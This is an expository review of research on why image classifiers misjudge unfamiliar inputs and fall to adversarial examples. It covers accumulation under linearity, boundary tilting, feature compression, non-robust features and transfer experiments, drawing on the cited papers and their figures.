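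These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for members of a known class. The figures therefore don't apply to unfamiliar inputs in general, but they do show a limit of learning from labels alone. If no listed class resembles the electric ray, the training data contain no examples that mark where the electric ray class ends. A network that generalises well to new photographs of rays may, for the same reason, extend the class to other fish. It could then place a Denison barb in the electric ray class, far from any boundary.

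### Declining to answer

A detector becomes useful when the system can abstain, for example by passing flagged inputs to a person. The threshold determines how often it abstains. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The system then wrongly flags 495 familiar inputs. A detector that accepts 64.4% of unfamiliar inputs flags about 36 of them, so only about one in 15 flagged inputs is unfamiliar. Even if the detector accepts only 20.9% of unfamiliar inputs, as fDBD did with Scale, only about one in seven flagged inputs is unfamiliar.

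The reason for abstaining also matters. If an input is ambiguous, the system can return all the plausible labels, as Wang and Qiao's acceptance regions do. If the input is unfamiliar, every label on the list may be wrong, and a person may need to add a new class.

Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones can waste effort when people label new training data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network on digits selected for labelling from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they selected the digits with the highest softmax entropy, the network's accuracy never rose above about 50%, since many of those digits had no single right answer. When they selected the digits with the lowest feature density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled digits.

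## Can adversarial examples arise without any overlap?

Adversarial examples can arise without class overlap in the data, junctions or superposition. A classifier can be easy to fool even if its classes are far apart in the data, there are only two of them, and its features don't share directions. One kind of overlap is always present, because an adversarial example is an input that the network assigns to one class and people assign to another. But this overlap only describes the mistake and doesn't explain why the boundary runs close to inputs when it could have been much farther away.

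### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, a change of 8/255 to each and weights of average size 0.05, the shift is 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.05, or about 4.8. That is enough to cancel a logit gap that gives the correct class a probability of 99%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the shift would typically be about 0.09.

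This argument doesn't require the classes to be close together. Goodfellow and colleagues make it for well-separated classes, where a change too small for a camera to record shouldn't affect the label. In one test, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. In a deep network, the logits changed almost linearly with the size of the perturbation.

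The main objection is that the score also grows with the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. At both sizes, a linear classifier had the same error, and a change of about 0.16 per pixel fooled it on 99% of the digits.

They also built a task where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the weights must also point in a direction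 that people don't associate with the classes.

Deep networks aren't exactly linear either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their attacked copies lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the path of a fast gradient sign attack crosses more pieces than a random path. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it only rules out exact linearity, because the logit gap can fall at a nearly steady rate along a path that crosses many pieces. A better test would compare the actual fall in the gap with ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient at the original image. If the two are close, accumulation explains the attack.

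The accumulation formula is the earlier estimate of ℓ∞ distance in another form. It doesn't explain why training puts the boundary so close to the inputs.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to both classes. Suppose all inputs lie on the x-axis, with class A between −2 and −1 and class B between 1 and 2. The boundary x = 0 is 1 away from the nearest input. The boundary x + 100y = 0 also labels every input correctly, but it is only 0.01 from the input (1, 0). Lowering y by 0.011 changes that input's predicted label, although the classes are 2 apart.

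Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line that joins the class averages. This angle is 0° for the upright boundary and 89.4° for the tilted one. Tilting can also create adversarial examples when the data are only nearly flat. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. By their formula, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

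In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. It was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, and the classifiers with the weakest penalties had overfitted. They suggest that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same problem, but they did not test this. One of their results also suggests that overfitting is not the only cause. When they rescaled the pixels to have equal variance, the most accurate classifier had a test error of 1.2% but a tilt of about 86°.

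Overlap can cause a boundary to tilt, although tilting can also happen without it. In another version of the black-and-white task, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error below 2.5%. A classifier that had to fit every training image tilted by 87°, which made the clear images very easy to attack. A classifier that could get some training images wrong tilted by only 3°. A few ambiguous images can therefore make clear images fragile, even if no ambiguous image is nearby. One could test whether this happens in a deep network by retraining it without the images that annotators dispute and measuring whether the boundary moves away from the remaining images.

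### Why random noise can miss a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a limit on how often random noise can reveal a nearby boundary. Suppose an input is at distance ε from a flat boundary. If one picks a random point within distance δ of the input, the chance that it lies across the boundary is at most

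½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Each factor is only slightly below 1, but there are so many that their product is very small. In 3,072 dimensions, noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack crosses the boundary at most once in ten million tries.

Sutton and colleagues then tested networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. An attack could fool these networks on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, the team tried 2,000 random changes at several sizes. The middle column below applies their formula to 2,000 tries.

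| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | Largest possible share of images mislabelled at least once, if boundaries were flat | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | effectively 0% | 0.17% |
| 5 times | effectively 0% | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 0.02% | 40.57% |

Noise was far less effective than an attack, but far more effective than it would be against a flat boundary at the measured distance. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack didn't find the shortest path to them. If the true distance were a third shorter, the figure in the last row would be consistent with the formula, but the one above it still would not.

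They also show that a gap between the classes helps keep random noise from revealing the weakness. In their model, each class fills half of a ball of radius 1, and the flat faces of the two halves are parallel with a gap between them. In high dimensions, almost all of a half-ball's volume lies near its flat face. With 3,072 dimensions and a gap of 0.1, an attack of length 0.1 can fool the classifier on at least 98% of inputs, while random noise up to length 0.5 changes fewer than one label in ten million. If the gap shrinks to zero, random noise reveals the weakness in any number of dimensions.

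The boundary in this model is already midway between the classes, so no training method could prevent every error under attacks larger than half the gap between them. The usual attacks on common image datasets are smaller than that, so the model explains why noise is a poor test of robustness but not why networks' boundaries lie so close to photographs.

### Using too little of the input

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are fragile because they base their decisions on a small part of the input. They prove that a network may withstand changes only about 1/√d as large as the best classifier can, where d is the input dimension.

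If 3,072 random inputs of 3,072 numbers each are drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and each input has its own class, any two inputs are about 78 apart. A classifier that picks the nearest one therefore withstands any change up to about 39. A linear network can instead give each input a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The weight vector for each class must then be perpendicular to the other 3,071 inputs, which leaves only one direction. The class's own input has a length of about 55, but its component in this direction is only about 1. A change of about 2 is enough to swap the correct logit with that of another class.

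The difference between random and worst-case changes can't be what makes the network in Gao and colleagues' example fragile, because the best classifier shows the same difference. Both can withstand random changes about √d times larger than the worst-case ones. The example therefore also counts against a common reading of the linear explanation, which attributes fragility to this difference.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. With half as many inputs, each input would have a component of length about 39 perpendicular to the others, and the linear network with the smallest weights would withstand changes of about 28. Gao and colleagues also prove a theorem for 2^d inputs in two classes, but it too assumes a linear network with exact outputs. For deep networks, they rely on a linear approximation near a single point. They report that their theory matches experiments on trained networks,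 but their proofs don't justify the term "root cause".

Feature compression has the same geometry as boundary tilting: in both, the weights point in a direction along which the data barely vary. It doesn't involve class overlap, since the inputs are far apart and the logits separate them perfectly. One can test for it by measuring the angle between the gradient of the logit gap and the difference between two images of different classes. If the angle is close to 90°, the network is using only a small part of what distinguishes the images.

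### Predictive but fragile features

A boundary might also tilt towards a direction because that direction helps to predict the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the allowed change to each input that lowers y·f(x) the most.

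For example, suppose every input of class B is (1, 0.01) and every input of class A is (−1, −0.01). Either coordinate alone predicts the class perfectly, but people notice only the first. A classifier that adds the first coordinate to 200 times the second gives B's inputs a score of 3. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.02 changes the score to −1, so the label becomes A. The classes are 2 apart, and the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

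Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real attacks change features like the second coordinate. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the original class.
2. Attack the image slightly, so that a standard network assigns it to the new class.
3. Label the attacked image with the new class, which looks wrong to people.
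4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the attacks added only meaningless noise, the new network would get about 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and added a version with attacks designed not to transfer to other networks.

| Experiment | Accuracy on ordinary images, random new classes | Accuracy on ordinary images, fixed rule |
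|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10, attacks that don't transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The fixed rule is the harder test, because the features people can see then consistently point to the wrong label. Accuracy well above 10% is strong evidence that ordinary attacks change patterns that help predict the class. It also counts against overfitting as a full explanation, since a direction that only helps memorise the training images wouldn't help a new network classify test images. These patterns can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

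But fragile features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. The last row of the table shows that a new network learns almost nothing from some attacks. That row may exaggerate the difference, because the non-transferable attacks also pushed other networks towards the original class and so may have strengthened patterns that contradict the new label.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is less convincing. They altered the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and standard training on these images then produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network had 42.2% robust accuracy at a radius of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found signs that the network had relearned fragile features from the altered images. Gao and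 colleagues object that a fragile feature may be one piece of a robust one, in which case removing it would discard useful information.

Fragile features tilt the boundary in the way Tanay and Griffin describe. The relabelling experiment can show whether the boundary tilts towards useful information or towards noise, which measuring the angle cannot do.

### Directions that serve both accuracy and attack

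Networks may be accurate and vulnerable for the same reason. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in input space along which decision boundaries curve most. Moving an image along one of these directions raised its score for "frog" in much the same way for most images, whatever they showed. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to an image of a deer made the network label it a frog.

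They then kept only each image's components along some of these directions. A fairly small number was often enough for the network to classify images about as well as before. Attacks confined to the groups of directions that mattered for accuracy needed only small changes, while attacks confined to other groups needed much larger ones. On MNIST and CIFAR images, the groups that were easiest to attack also contained much of the images' visible content. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of tilting, in which attacks use directions where the data hardly vary.

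Discarding some input directions can make a network look more robust than it is. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels on each side and enlarged them again before classifying them. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and attacks made for the original network changed the labels of 33% of images, down from 100%. But doubling the norm of the attacks raised that figure to 77%. Increasing the norm tenfold raised it to 98%, though the attacks still had only about 2% of the image's norm.

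Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. That holds for the networks they tested, but not necessarily for networks trained in other ways. The adversarially trained network that holds the CIFAR-10 record is far more robust than a standard one and still accurate on ordinary images.

Their results don't show whether the classes overlap along the directions an attack uses. One could test this by projecting many images of frogs and deer onto each of these directions and comparing the two distributions. If the classes overlap heavily in each direction but hardly at all when the directions are combined, the network is adding up many weak clues, and an attacker can shift all of them slightly, as in the linear explanation.

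### Boundaries that follow the data

The dimpled-manifold account applies a similar idea to deep networks. Photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. In this account, the boundary lies close to the surface almost everywhere, with shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. A short step straight off the surface can then cross the boundary, even if the classes are far apart on the surface. Sutton and colleagues list this account alongside boundary tilting as a geometric explanation of adversarial examples.

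Ordinary training can leave a boundary closer to the data than it needs to be. Each training step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights. If every input has y = 0, as in the tilting example, the weight for y keeps its random starting value. If that value is 3 and training sets the weight for x to 1, the boundary is only 0.32 from (1, 0), although it could have been 1 away. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that two-layer networks trained on data from a low-dimensional surface are fragile.

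Critics can point to the relabelling experiment, because a new network shouldn't be able to learn the classes from attacked images if the attacks only moved them off the surface. They can also cite Jetley and colleagues' finding that attacks use the directions that matter for accuracy. A direct test would split each attack into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, then check which part changes the label, but this requires an accurate model of the surface, which nobody has for photographs.

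### Separating shared features from quirks of one network

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks exploit features of the data and how many exploit quirks of a single network, which they call adversarial bugs. They attacked one ResNet-50 and ran the attacked images through four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values. They then divided the change in the four networks' average output by its typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the attack affected almost only its target, and a value of 1 means it changed the other networks' average output as much as a full change of class would.

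The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that radius.

| Attack radius | Standard training | Training with SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

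Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit features of the data. But the measure is based on transfer, and larger attacks tend to transfer better anyway because they go further past the first network's boundary. The trend in the table would therefore appear even if the networks had similar boundaries for some reason other than shared features.

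Better evidence that the two kinds of attack differ comes from slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the attacked images. After these changes, 95% of the images from ordinary attacks kept the wrong label. Of the images from attacks designed not to transfer, only 4% kept it and 86% went back to the correct one.

SAM, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, greatly reduced the share of bugs at small radii but didn't make the shared features any harder to change. The average attack that changed them had an ℓ2 length of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. At a radius of 8/255, hardly any successful attacks on the standard network were bugs, so a defence that removed only bugs would do little at that radius.
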